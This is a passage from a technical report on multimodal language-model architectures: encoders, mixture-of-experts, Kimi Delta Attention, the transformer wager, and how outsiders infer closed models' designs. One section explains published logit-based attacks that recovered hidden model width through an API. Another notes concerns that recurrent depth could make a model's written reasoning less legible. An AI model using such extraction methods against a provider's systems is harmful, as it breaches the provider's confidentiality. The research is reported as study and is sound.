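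Encoder-free input dates back to at least 2023, when Fuyu projected image patches straight into its transformer. Gemma 4 and Inkling extended the method to sound, and *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* describes them as the first large open models without encoders to handle text, images and audio together. The method is not limited to small models, since even a smaller version of Inkling has 276 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion per token.

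Encoders also complicate training on many processors, because the number and size of images vary from batch to batch and the processors that hold the encoder get an uneven load. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot solved this without dropping the encoder by putting a copy of the encoder on every processor, dividing the images evenly among them and running the language model afterwards. The model trained at 90% of the efficiency of text-only training.

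Other developers built models that generate more than text. In April 2026, LongCat-Next could take in and produce text, images and sound, and SenseNova-U1 could take in and produce text and images. Siyu An and colleagues argue for using one network for both understanding and generation because it avoids the bottleneck between a model that reads images and a separate system that makes them.

| Model | Date | Parameters (active per token) | How images enter | Output |
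|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 2022 | 80 billion (all) | Encoder, resampler, cross-attention | Text |
| LLaVA | 2023 | 13 billion (all) | Encoder and connector | Text |
| Chameleon | May 2024 | 34 billion (all) | Discrete tokens | Text, images |
| Transfusion | August 2024 | 7 billion (all) | Continuous patches | Text, images |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion (17 billion) | Encoder and connector | Text |
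| BAGEL | May 2025 | 14 billion (7 billion) | Continuous vectors from two encoders | Text, images, video |
| Emu3.5 | October 2025 | 34.1 billion (all) | Discrete tokens | Text, images, video |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | Encoder and connector | Text |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion) | Encoder and connector | Text |
| SenseNova-U1 | April 2026 | 18 billion (8 billion) | Discrete tokens | Text, images |
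| LongCat-Next | April 2026 | 68.5 billion (3 billion) | Discrete tokens | Text, images, audio |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 12 billion (all) | Raw patches, no encoder | Text |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Encoder and connector | Text |

The "discrete" labels for SenseNova-U1 and LongCat-Next come from Siyu An and colleagues. The four models in the table with more than 100 billion parameters all use an encoder and connector and answer in text. The models that produce images are much smaller. Kimi K3's encoder has 401 million parameters, or 0.014% of the total, so removing it would save almost no memory.

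### Mixtures of experts

Flamingo used all of its parameters for every token, but the very large models in the table use 3% to 5% of theirs. Leading text-only models use a similar share. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%.

The active share of parameters fell steeply when developers switched from dense models, but it has not fallen steadily since. In Alibaba's Qwen models it fell from 9.4% in Qwen3-VL (22 billion of 235 billion parameters), from September 2025, to 4.3% in Qwen3.5 (17 billion of 397 billion), which *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates to 15 February 2026. But in Moonshot's models it rose from 3.1% in Kimi K2.5 to 3.7% in Kimi K3, and the number of active parameters more than tripled, from 32 billion to 104 billion.

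This happened even though Kimi K3 selects a smaller proportion of its experts. Kimi K2.5 uses 8 of 384 experts per layer (2.1%), while Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 (1.8%), plus two shared experts that process every token. The settings that SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reproduces from Moonshot's published files explain the difference. Each selectable expert works on vectors of 3,584 numbers and has 3,072 hidden units. If it has the usual three matrices, it contains 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters. With 896 in each of 92 layers, these experts hold about 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, but the 16 selected per layer contain only about 49 billion in total. The other 55 billion active parameters must be in parts that every token passes through, such as attention and the shared experts. Someone monitoring only the expert counts would conclude that Moonshot's models had become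 sparser.

Sparse models are harder to train. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest learn little and the processors that hold them sit idle. Developers often add a penalty for uneven use of experts to the training objective. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes routing as a central difficulty with 896 experts. The company's solution, Quantile Balancing, assigns tokens according to where the router's scores fall in their overall distribution and removes a setting that developers previously had to tune by hand.

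Dense models remain competitive where memory is scarce. In a June 2026 ranking based on blind human votes between pairs of text answers, the dense 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 1451 and Qwen3.5 scored 1444, a difference within the margin of error. Gemma uses nearly twice as many parameters per token, but its weights take up less than a tenth of the space.

### Attention with a fixed-size memory

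Developers have also redesigned the main network's attention. Ordinary attention applies each new token's query to the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which software stores in a cache that grows with the text. The computation grows even faster. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, explains that doubling a sequence's length quadruples the computation. Images, videos and long sessions of automated work produce very long sequences, so this growth has become a more pressing problem.

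One remedy is to have most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, as five of every six layers do in the larger Gemma 4 models. The sixth attends to the whole text. The developers also reused the keys as the values in these full-text layers, which, together with a change to how the model encodes position, cuts the cache for those layers by 37.5%.

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether in the layers that use it. Ordinary attention applies softmax to the scores for all earlier tokens at once, so the layer has to have all the keys at hand. Linear attention omits the softmax. The output for a query q is then just the sum of all earlier values, each multiplied by the dot product of q with its key, and one matrix S can hold everything this sum requires. For each token with key k and value v, the layer does two things:

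S ← S + k vᵀ

output = Sᵀ q

S has one row for each number in the key and one column for each number in the value. Its size stays the same however long the text becomes, so researchers call it a fixed-size state.

Suppose, for example, that a token gives the colour of a bus, with the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 1). The top row of S becomes (5, 1), and a later query of (1, 0) correctly returns (5, 1). If someone then repaints the bus, a new token has the same key but the value (3, 1). The layer adds the new value to the old one, so the same query returns (8, 2), which matches neither colour.

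Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the version in Kimi K3, corrects the old entry. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model that also uses KDA, describes its operations, which amount to these steps for each token:

1. Fade the old state. The layer multiplies each row of S by its own factor between 0 and 1, which gives S′. The model computes these factors from the current token, so it can forget some information quickly and keep the rest.
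2. Look up what the state already holds for the new key, which is S′ᵀk. In the example, without fading, this is (5, 1).
3. Subtract that from the new value. The difference is (3, 1) − (5, 1) = (−2, 0).
4. Write the difference into the state, scaled by a learned strength β: S ← S′ + β k (v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ. With β = 1, the top row becomes (3, 1), the new colour.
5. Multiply the state by the query to obtain the output, as before.

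Gated DeltaNet, the earlier method in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, follows the same steps as KDA but has a single fading factor for each attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer). The AliceAI developers compared the two methods in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Loss was about 0.02 lower with KDA, and mathematics scores were 2 to 6 percentage points higher.

A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information. If a key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be fully independent, and any further entries interfere with old ones. Ai2 found the expected weakness when it compared a plain transformer with its Olmo Hybrid, which combines recurrent layers of this general kind with ordinary attention. The hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, and words that depend on following the story, such as pronouns. Its advantage almost disappeared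 when the text repeated an earlier passage exactly, because ordinary attention can look up the passage directly. Most developers therefore keep some full-attention layers. The AliceAI developers use three KDA layers for each full-attention layer, and the Qwen team chose a similar mixture for Qwen3.5.

According to the published layer list, 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use full attention (every fourth layer up to layer 92, plus layer 93). The other 69, or 74%, use KDA. The full-attention layers also save memory by using multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token.

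The settings allow a calculation of the memory that one text of 1,048,576 tokens, the model's maximum, would need:

- Each KDA layer has 96 heads, and each head has a state of 128 × 128 numbers. That is 1,572,864 numbers per layer and about 108.5 million for all 69 layers, regardless of the text's length.
- Each full-attention layer stores 512 numbers per token, so the 24 layers together store 12,288. For the maximum length, this comes to about 12.9 billion.

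| Design with 93 layers | Numbers stored per token | Total at 1,048,576 tokens | Memory at 2 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention throughout | 2,285,568 | 2.4 trillion | 4,790 GB |
| MLA throughout | 47,616 | 49.9 billion | 100 GB |
| Kimi K3 (24 MLA, 69 KDA) | 12,288, plus a fixed 108.5 million | 13.0 billion | 26 GB |

The first two rows are hypothetical models with the same number of layers and heads. Replacing MLA with KDA in 69 layers cuts memory at the maximum length by a factor of 3.8, or 74%. MLA itself cuts memory by a factor of 48 compared with ordinary attention. If the software also stores the 64 further numbers per key listed in the settings, the MLA figures rise by an eighth and the saving hardly changes.

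A KDA layer's state takes as much space as an MLA layer's cache for 3,072 tokens, if both use the same precision, so the hybrid needs more memory than MLA alone for shorter texts and less for longer ones. The design is therefore useful for long documents, videos and software projects. Moonshot reports that KDA makes generation up to 6.3 times faster with a million tokens of context.

KDA also complicates caching for the software that runs the model. When many requests begin with the same text, a provider can normally store the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. A KDA state combines everything up to the latest token, so the software can't cut it back to an earlier point and has to save separate copies along the way. Moonshot wrote its own version of this caching and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

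Kimi K3 also changes how information moves between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, which the next layer receives. Attention Residuals, as Moonshot calls them, let a layer assign different weights to the results of earlier layers. Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 to the new architecture combined with better training and data recipes.

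Hybrid models did not catch on at first. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a newsletter article, reports that Mamba and StripedHyena drew wide interest in December 2023 because they raised doubts about whether models needed full attention. These early models faded because they were difficult to implement and train, open-source tools supported them poorly, and their quality fell behind at larger sizes. By 2026, many developers were adopting hybrids at the same time.

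### How the expectations of 2024 turned out

In their May 2024 classification, Wadekar and colleagues expected Types C and D to be at the forefront of any-to-any models, and thought state-space models might become a strong alternative to transformers in such models. A state-space model processes a sequence by updating a fixed-size state with each token. The best-known example is Mamba, which already had two vision-language versions, VL-Mamba and Cobra.

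The expectation about Type D, the class with discrete tokens, has held up well. Siyu An and colleagues list 13 models from after May 2024 that both take in and produce combinations of modalities, and they mark seven as using discrete tokens, including Emu3.5 and LongCat-Next. This mark does not always mean that a model is strictly Type D. Janus-Pro has one, but it uses discrete tokens only to produce images and takes images in through an ordinary encoder.

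The result is less clear for Type C. The other six models on the list, including Transfusion and BAGEL, keep images continuous, as Type C models do. But Wadekar and colleagues had in mind systems such as NExT-GPT, which join an existing encoder, language model and image generator. Transfusion's main network does the denoising itself, which the four types don't cover because they classify models by how inputs enter. BAGEL has separate weights for understanding and generation, which could put it in Type B, the class with custom internal layers. The list also doesn't show whether systems like NExT-GPT fell out of use, since Siyu An and colleagues deliberately exclude models assembled from finished parts.

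Encoder-free models fit the four types no better. Wadekar and colleagues placed Fuyu in the same sub-type as LLaVA, which has an encoder, so the Gemma 4 model without an encoder would presumably belong there too. Kimi K3 would be Type C based on its connector, but the rule that moved MoE-LLaVA to Type B would put Kimi K3 there as well. Someone who tracked only the four types from 2024 to 2026 would also have missed that some models began denoising inside the main network.

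State-space models have not replaced transformers, and none of the leading any-to-any models in the table above is a state-space model, but closely related ideas have spread through hybrid models. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* treats state-space models and linear attention as one family because nearly all of them fit the same equation for updating a state. Mamba-2 counts as both. On that view, three quarters of Kimi K3's attention layers belong to the family that Wadekar and colleagues expected to compete with transformers. They were right that the idea would be useful, but Kimi K3 uses these layers alongside full attention and produces only text.

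### A wager on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made a public bet on a similar question with Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027, according to the terms quoted in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the outcome.

In October 2022, Rush explained his side of the bet to the linguist Chris Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*. He had taken the bet because S4, a state-space model, had done well on various tasks, and because he wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically new. He expected to lose. He said that training a very large model requires years of planning, which discourages risky changes, and that chip makers design hardware for transformers, which makes alternatives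 even harder to explore. He had also found that the transformer's core design had changed little since 2017.

Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle. Traders on Manifold put his chances at 64% in April 2026. A parallel question, opened in May 2024 on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 90% in 2025, though it had only 16 forecasters. One Manifold trader dropped a bet on Rush after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. The wager was still open in early December 2026, with less than four weeks left.

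The bet's terms leave unclear whether a hybrid would count as a transformer. According to another Manifold trader who asked him, Rush counts a mixture of experts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. A third trader asked about Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, and got no clear answer. Potts had asked Rush whether any model with dot-product attention would make Rush lose the bet, and Rush answered that he and Frankle would have to work it out.

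Kimi K3 would be hard to classify. It keeps the transformer's overall plan, and 24 of its 93 layers use full attention. Frankle can count it if any full attention is enough, but not if most layers must use it. The phrase "Transformer-like" fits the looser reading better, though Rush could fairly reply that the other 69 layers derive from the kind of research he was betting on.

Kimi K3 may not settle the wager anyway, because the wager is about the best models. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it said the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its model's architecture.

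## How can outsiders know the architecture of a closed model?

Outsiders depend on company documents, leaks and estimates to learn about a closed model's internal design, and these rarely establish more than one or two attributes. The developer sells access to the model but keeps its files private. Outsiders can still observe which kinds of input the model accepts and what it produces. By contrast, Moonshot published Kimi K3's files, so anyone can look up how many layers and experts that model has.

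### What developers publish

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 set the pattern for what developers disclose about closed models. It described GPT-4 as a transformer that was trained to predict the next token, accepted text and images, and produced text. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) discloses slightly more. It identifies Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer with native support for text, images and audio, but omits the number of parameters, the number of experts and how images enter the network.

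Later Gemini model cards are harder to use because each refers to the previous card for its architecture. Among Google DeepMind's cards, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers to the card for 3.6 Flash, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) to the one for 3.5 Flash, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) to the one for 3 Flash. Each card describes its model as "based on" the previous one, which suggests that the basic design carried over. But the 3.7 Flash card also mentions algorithmic improvements to the model's "core reasoning foundation" without specifying whether they changed the network or only its training.

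The chapter on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning in general terms, but not architecture, size or encoders. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), which European law requires, has no field for architecture. It does state that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. A model based on its predecessor usually inherits most of the design, so OpenAI had more freedom to change it by not building Astra that way.

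Anthropic's system cards for its 2025 Claude models, like OpenAI's, report safety tests at length but give no parameter count or description of the network.

| Model | What the developer has stated about architecture | Size | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Transformer | Withheld | Text, images | Text |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Sparse MoE transformer | Not stated | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
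| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Gemini combined with generative media models | Not stated | Text, images, video (version 1.1) | Video, and possibly text (version 1.1) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Reference to an earlier card | Not stated | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Some use of recurrent depth, after a press report | Not stated | Text, images | Text |

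The input and output columns are the most reliable because any customer can test them. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as the model's inputs. GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 successor, takes the same inputs and answers in text, according to TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists newer cards for Gemini 4 Argon (updated 13 October) and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (5 November), which a tracker would check before extending the table.

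Even these columns can be uncertain. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists text and video as outputs and an input limit of 131,072 tokens. Google's developer page, *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists video as the only output and a limit of 1,048,576 tokens. The two pages may describe different services built on the same model.

A list of inputs and outputs also describes a product, which may contain several networks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the card for the first version, describes the product as a combination of "Gemini's intelligence" with the company's generative media models. That wording could equally describe a single network that makes video itself, as Transfusion does with images, or a language model joined to a separate generator, as in NExT-GPT. A customer who receives a video can't tell which design produced it.

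### A design that became public through the press

The table's entry on recurrent depth comes from a leak. In early September 2026, just before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used an unusual technique in the model. Kahn (2026) explained in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI applied recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, to part of the network. Several OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique's use to keep the model's written reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised to share more details of the architecture later.

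In a looped transformer, the vectors pass through some of the layers several times before the model produces a token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times. It performs 40 + 20 × 4 = 120 layers' worth of computation with 60 layers' worth of weights. (These figures are invented; OpenAI has not given Astra's.) For such a model, even an exact parameter count would not indicate the computation per token, and C ≈ 6ND would underestimate training compute.

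The leak shows how a tracker might learn of an important change, but leaks are a poor basis for routine monitoring. Journalists report what sources tell them and what readers will find alarming, so they are unlikely to report that a company kept its old image encoder.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, input and output modalities, main design choices and the computing resources used in training. Developers must give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, and officials must keep it confidential. Annex XII has a shorter list of information for companies that build products on the model, and it also includes the architecture and number of parameters.

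The Code of Practice, a voluntary means of showing compliance, turns these lists into a form. OpenAI states in its summary for Astra that it has signed the Code. On the form, developers give the authorities an exact parameter total, while companies that build on the model receive only a size range. Developers also give a general description of the architecture, for which the form's example is "a transformer architecture". An answer that general would be the same for nearly every model in the previous chapter. Authorities can learn more from a separate entry on design choices.

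| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | On request | General description | No requirement |
| Number of parameters | Exact total, on request | Size range | No requirement |
| Input and output modalities | On request | Yes | No requirement |
| Training data | Detailed, on request | Limited | Summary |

The public therefore sees only the summary of training data, which is easy to misread. OpenAI ticked text, images, audio and video as modalities in Astra's training data. Anyone who copied those four into a table of inputs would list Astra as accepting audio and video. Further down, OpenAI describes a "text-output model" and says the corpus includes audiovisual content used through captions, transcripts, metadata or related text. So much of the audio may have reached the network as text, which is consistent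 with the product not accepting audio input.

The quantities are given as ranges with no upper limit. Astra's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens in all, so it could well fall in the same top range for text. Outsiders also can't estimate training compute from these ranges without a parameter count.

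The law exempts developers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. This exemption gives open developers a legal reason to publish their designs, whereas closed developers can comply without making theirs public.

Companies have not voluntarily disclosed enough to show outsiders the architecture of closed models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators, some of which concern model size and architecture. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The index found companies most secretive about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release. Because the overall score combines these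 topics with architecture, it is a weak guide to how much a company has disclosed about its model's architecture.

### Measuring a hidden network through its outputs

In 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) showed that a model's outputs can reveal one architectural number exactly. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta) described a similar method the same year.

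The method relies on the last step of a language model. The final layer produces a vector h of d numbers, where d is the width of the network. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W h

The vocabulary size V is much larger than the width d. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its smaller versions had widths of one or two thousand. Each answer is a list of 50,257 scores, but these lists can vary in only d independent ways because each is a combination of the d columns of W. A researcher can send the model several thousand different prompts, stack the lists in a table and calculate how many are independent. As prompts are added, this count stops rising at d. OpenAI's interface returned only some of the scores at a time, but it let users raise the score of a chosen token, so the researchers could make it return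 the scores of hidden tokens and then subtract the increase.

Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on each of two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. A tracker can go from width to size with one more assumption. In a standard dense transformer, the attention matrices of a layer contain about 4d² weights and the feed-forward network about 8d², or 12d² together. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists a model of width 1,024 with 24 layers:

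- The layers contain 12 × 24 × 1,024² ≈ 302 million parameters.
- The vocabulary matrix adds 50,257 × 1,024 ≈ 51 million.
- The total is about 353 million, and OpenAI's paper lists 350 million.

The same calculation for width 2,048 gives 1.31 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion in the paper. The method works because OpenAI had already published the number of layers and the models were dense.

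Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, had a width of about 4,096. Open dense models of that width usually have 32 layers, which gives 12 × 32 × 4,096² ≈ 6.4 billion parameters, or about 7 billion with the vocabulary. But the width left the model's total size largely uncertain because, as Finlayson and colleagues noted, a mixture of experts could be larger. The largest Qwen3-VL, for example, has the same width but 235 billion parameters, more than thirty times as many.

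OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack, so it no longer works as published and trackers have to rely on cruder signals.

### Price and speed

A model's price is a weak clue to its number of active parameters. Models that do more computation per token cost more to run, but price also depends on how quickly the customer wants answers. TrustList gives the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $40 per million output tokens. Customers who can wait pay half, those who want faster answers pay double, and the fastest service costs three times the standard price, rising to six times in March 2027. The same model will then sell for between $20 and $240, so a tracker who took price as a measure of size would get estimates that differ by a factor of twelve.

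Comparing standard prices over time avoids part of this problem, but it misses changes in how many tokens a job takes. The price of output tokens fell by a fifth, from $50 per million for GPT-6 Astra to $40 for GPT-6.2. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beats the old one on a test of professional workflows at less than a third of the cost. If each token costs 80% as much and the whole job costs under 33% as much, the new model needs at most about 0.33/0.80 ≈ 41% as many tokens, assuming a similar mix of charges. Most of the saving would come from using fewer tokens, which developers can achieve through training alone.

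The reduced rate OpenAI charges for input that its servers have already processed and stored is a possible clue to the design. It fell from $1.00 per million tokens with GPT-6 Astra, a tenth of the normal input price, to $0.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth. A network with a smaller cache, such as one with linear attention in many layers, would make storage cheaper and could explain the change. Better server software or a decision to attract customers who run long tasks could also explain it, and outsiders can't tell from the price list which explanation is more likely.

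Speed has a firmer physical basis. To produce a token for one user, the processors have to read the active weights from memory, so bandwidth limits how large those weights can be:

active parameters ≤ bandwidth / (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

In an invented example, the group of processors serving a model reads memory at 20 terabytes per second, each parameter takes up one byte, and the model produces 100 tokens per second. The model can then have at most 200 billion active parameters. If the provider stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit doubles to 400 billion. Many providers also let a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. If three tokens survive each check on average, the large model reads its weights only a third as often, and the limit rises to 1.2 trillion. The customer sees 100 tokens per second in every case. The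 formula also gives only an upper limit, because a small model on crowded servers can be slow.

### What a model remembers

Another approach is to test how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can work out many answers by reasoning, but it can't deduce the birthplace of a little-known chemist, so it has to store that fact in its weights or look it up. The tracker asks questions about increasingly obscure subjects, plots the scores of open models against their known sizes, and uses the trend to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

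Allen-Zhu and Li measured the storage capacity this idea relies on in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). They trained small models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about two bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when trained on each fact 100 times. A tracker who doesn't know how often the developer repeated its data can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even under laboratory conditions. Errors are larger for commercial models, because developers choose which subjects to include and train some models to decline to answer when uncertain.

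In the same study, a mixture of 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters for each token but lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity. Recall therefore depends on the total number of parameters, while price and speed depend more on the active ones. A closed model that recalls many facts and runs fast is probably a sparse mixture of experts. A looped model would use more computation than its recall suggests. Comparing recall with price and speed can narrow down the type of design even when each size estimate is poor, provided the tracker tests the model without search tools.

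### Open models from the same company

Google introduced Gemma 4 as built from the "same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3" (Google's *Gemma 4*). Outsiders might therefore infer Gemini's design from Gemma's. This guess can be checked against the little that Google DeepMind has disclosed about Gemini 3 Pro.

A tracker who inferred Gemini 3 Pro's architecture from the largest Gemma 4 would have made two mistakes. That Gemma is dense and accepts text, images and video but not audio, while Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture of experts and does accept audio. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma also uses a mixture of experts, and smaller versions accept audio, but nothing indicated which of the family's features Gemini shared. Similarly, the encoder-free 12-billion-parameter version shows that Google DeepMind can build such a model, but not whether any Gemini is one.

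OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have similarly misled anyone who used it to infer GPT-5's architecture. OpenAI released it two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, but it handles only text, while GPT-5 also accepts images. Companies design open models to run on other people's hardware and have commercial reasons to leave out their best ideas. An open model is therefore weak evidence of how a company's closed models are built, though it is good evidence of what the company knows how to do.

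### The open frontier and the closed one

Lists of architectures inherit all these gaps. Siyu An and colleagues restrict their comparison table to open models or technical reports "with verified architecture and parameter transparency", though one entry, the video generator Kling-Omni, has no parameter count. None of the 43 entries comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the only ones from Google are two Gemma models. The table can therefore show trends only among developers who publish.

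This affects the finding that the largest documented models answer only in text and that those producing images are much smaller. Gemini Omni produces video, and its size is unknown. If it is a single large network, the pattern would reflect open developers' budgets rather than a limit on the method.

A tracker can state how much the missing models might matter. Siyu An and colleagues mark seven of the 13 mixed-output models released after May 2024 (54%) as using discrete tokens. If closed developers released five more such models in that time, the true share could be anywhere from 39% (7/18, if none of the five used discrete tokens) to 67% (12/18, if all did). The data can't narrow that range, and a chart showing only 54% would hide it.

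The capability gap between published designs and closed models is easier to measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. Eight points is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, for example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and the closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

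More recent comparisons in particular fields show wider gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The most relevant result for multimodal models is from September, when Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning on 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture being assembled. The top score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. The test is small, but it gives some reason to doubt that the four-month lag holds for vision.

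None of these figures measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in architecture. An open developer can adopt a design before closed ones do. Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention, for example, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses something like it. A closed model's design can also stay secret long after open models match its scores.

Epoch AI's data on training compute are less certain or missing when a developer withholds its model's design. Its table lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which anyone can reproduce from Moonshot's report (6 × 32 billion active parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴). The figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, is labelled speculative, and the entries for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are blank. A record of architectures needs the same kind of labels. It should list "recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra" as a press report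 that the developer acknowledged, with the extent unknown, and should always distinguish an estimate based on price from a number in a published settings file.

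## Does architecture matter when data and compute are held equal?

Architecture affects how much a model learns from a given amount of data and compute, but some design choices matter far more than others. In controlled experiments, a separate image encoder helped mainly when it was pretrained. A mixture of experts lowered loss at the same computation per token, though it needed more memory. Researchers also produced large differences in ability by changing the training data but not the architecture.

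Because commercial models differ in data and compute as well as design, researchers train families of small models that differ in one respect. They still have to choose what to hold equal. An encoder adds parameters and computation, so two models with the same training compute will differ in size or in the number of tokens they are trained on. A common solution is to fix a compute budget, train several sizes of each design on as many tokens as the budget allows, and keep the size with the lowest loss. Repeating this at several budgets shows how each design's best loss changes with compute, without a poor choice of size skewing the comparison.

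### Encoders that start from random weights

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, partly to find out whether a separate image encoder is worth having. The models had roughly 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, and the dense ones trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The data was 45% image captions, 45% web documents that mix text and images, and 10% plain text. The encoder-free models received image patches through a single matrix, while the others first passed them through a vision transformer modelled on CLIP. Both designs, including the encoder, started from random weights, and the encoder's computation counted towards the compute budget.

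Loss fell with compute (C) at almost the same rate in both designs, in proportion to C^−0.0494 with an encoder and C^−0.0492 without one. At those rates, ten times the compute lowers loss by 10.75% and 10.71%, respectively. The encoder-free models had slightly lower loss at small sizes, but the difference shrank as the models grew. The encoder-free models also trained faster and used less memory on the same 16 processors. For a given amount of training compute, the best encoder-free model was trained on more tokens and had fewer parameters, so it would take less compute to run.

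To check whether loss was a fair guide to performance here, the researchers tuned models of about 1.5 billion parameters on LLaVA's instruction data and tested them on five sets of questions about images.

| Accuracy (%) | Encoder-based | Encoder-free | Encoder-free MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 25.8 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| OKVQA (outside knowledge) | 50.1 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
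| GQA (objects and their relations) | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind people) | 22.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Average | 46.8 | 47.6 | 48.2 |

TextVQA and OKVQA account for nearly all of the encoder-free model's 0.8-point lead over the encoder-based one. On the other three tests, the models score within half a point of each other. Differences this small could easily change in a repeat training run.

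### Encoders that arrive already trained

Most developers start with a pretrained encoder instead of training one from random weights, and this changes the comparison. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared encoder-free models with models built around SigLIP 2, a pretrained encoder with about 400 million parameters. They trained both designs at 11 sizes, from 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters. Both used the same mixture-of-experts network, the same data (half text, half multimodal) and the same number of image tokens, one per 32-by-32-pixel square.

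On plain text, the encoder-free models needed only about 2% more compute to reach the same loss as the models with image encoders. A small gap was expected because text doesn't pass through an image encoder, and it suggests that the two families were well matched.

The encoder-free models did worse on text that accompanies images. At the largest budget, 10²¹ FLOP, their compute efficiency gain relative to the encoder-based models was 0.62, which means they needed about 1.6 times as much compute (1/0.62) for the same loss. They also needed a main network with about 1.25 times the computation per token. But their loss was falling faster. Chen and colleagues described the best loss at each budget with this formula:

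L = E + K/C^γ

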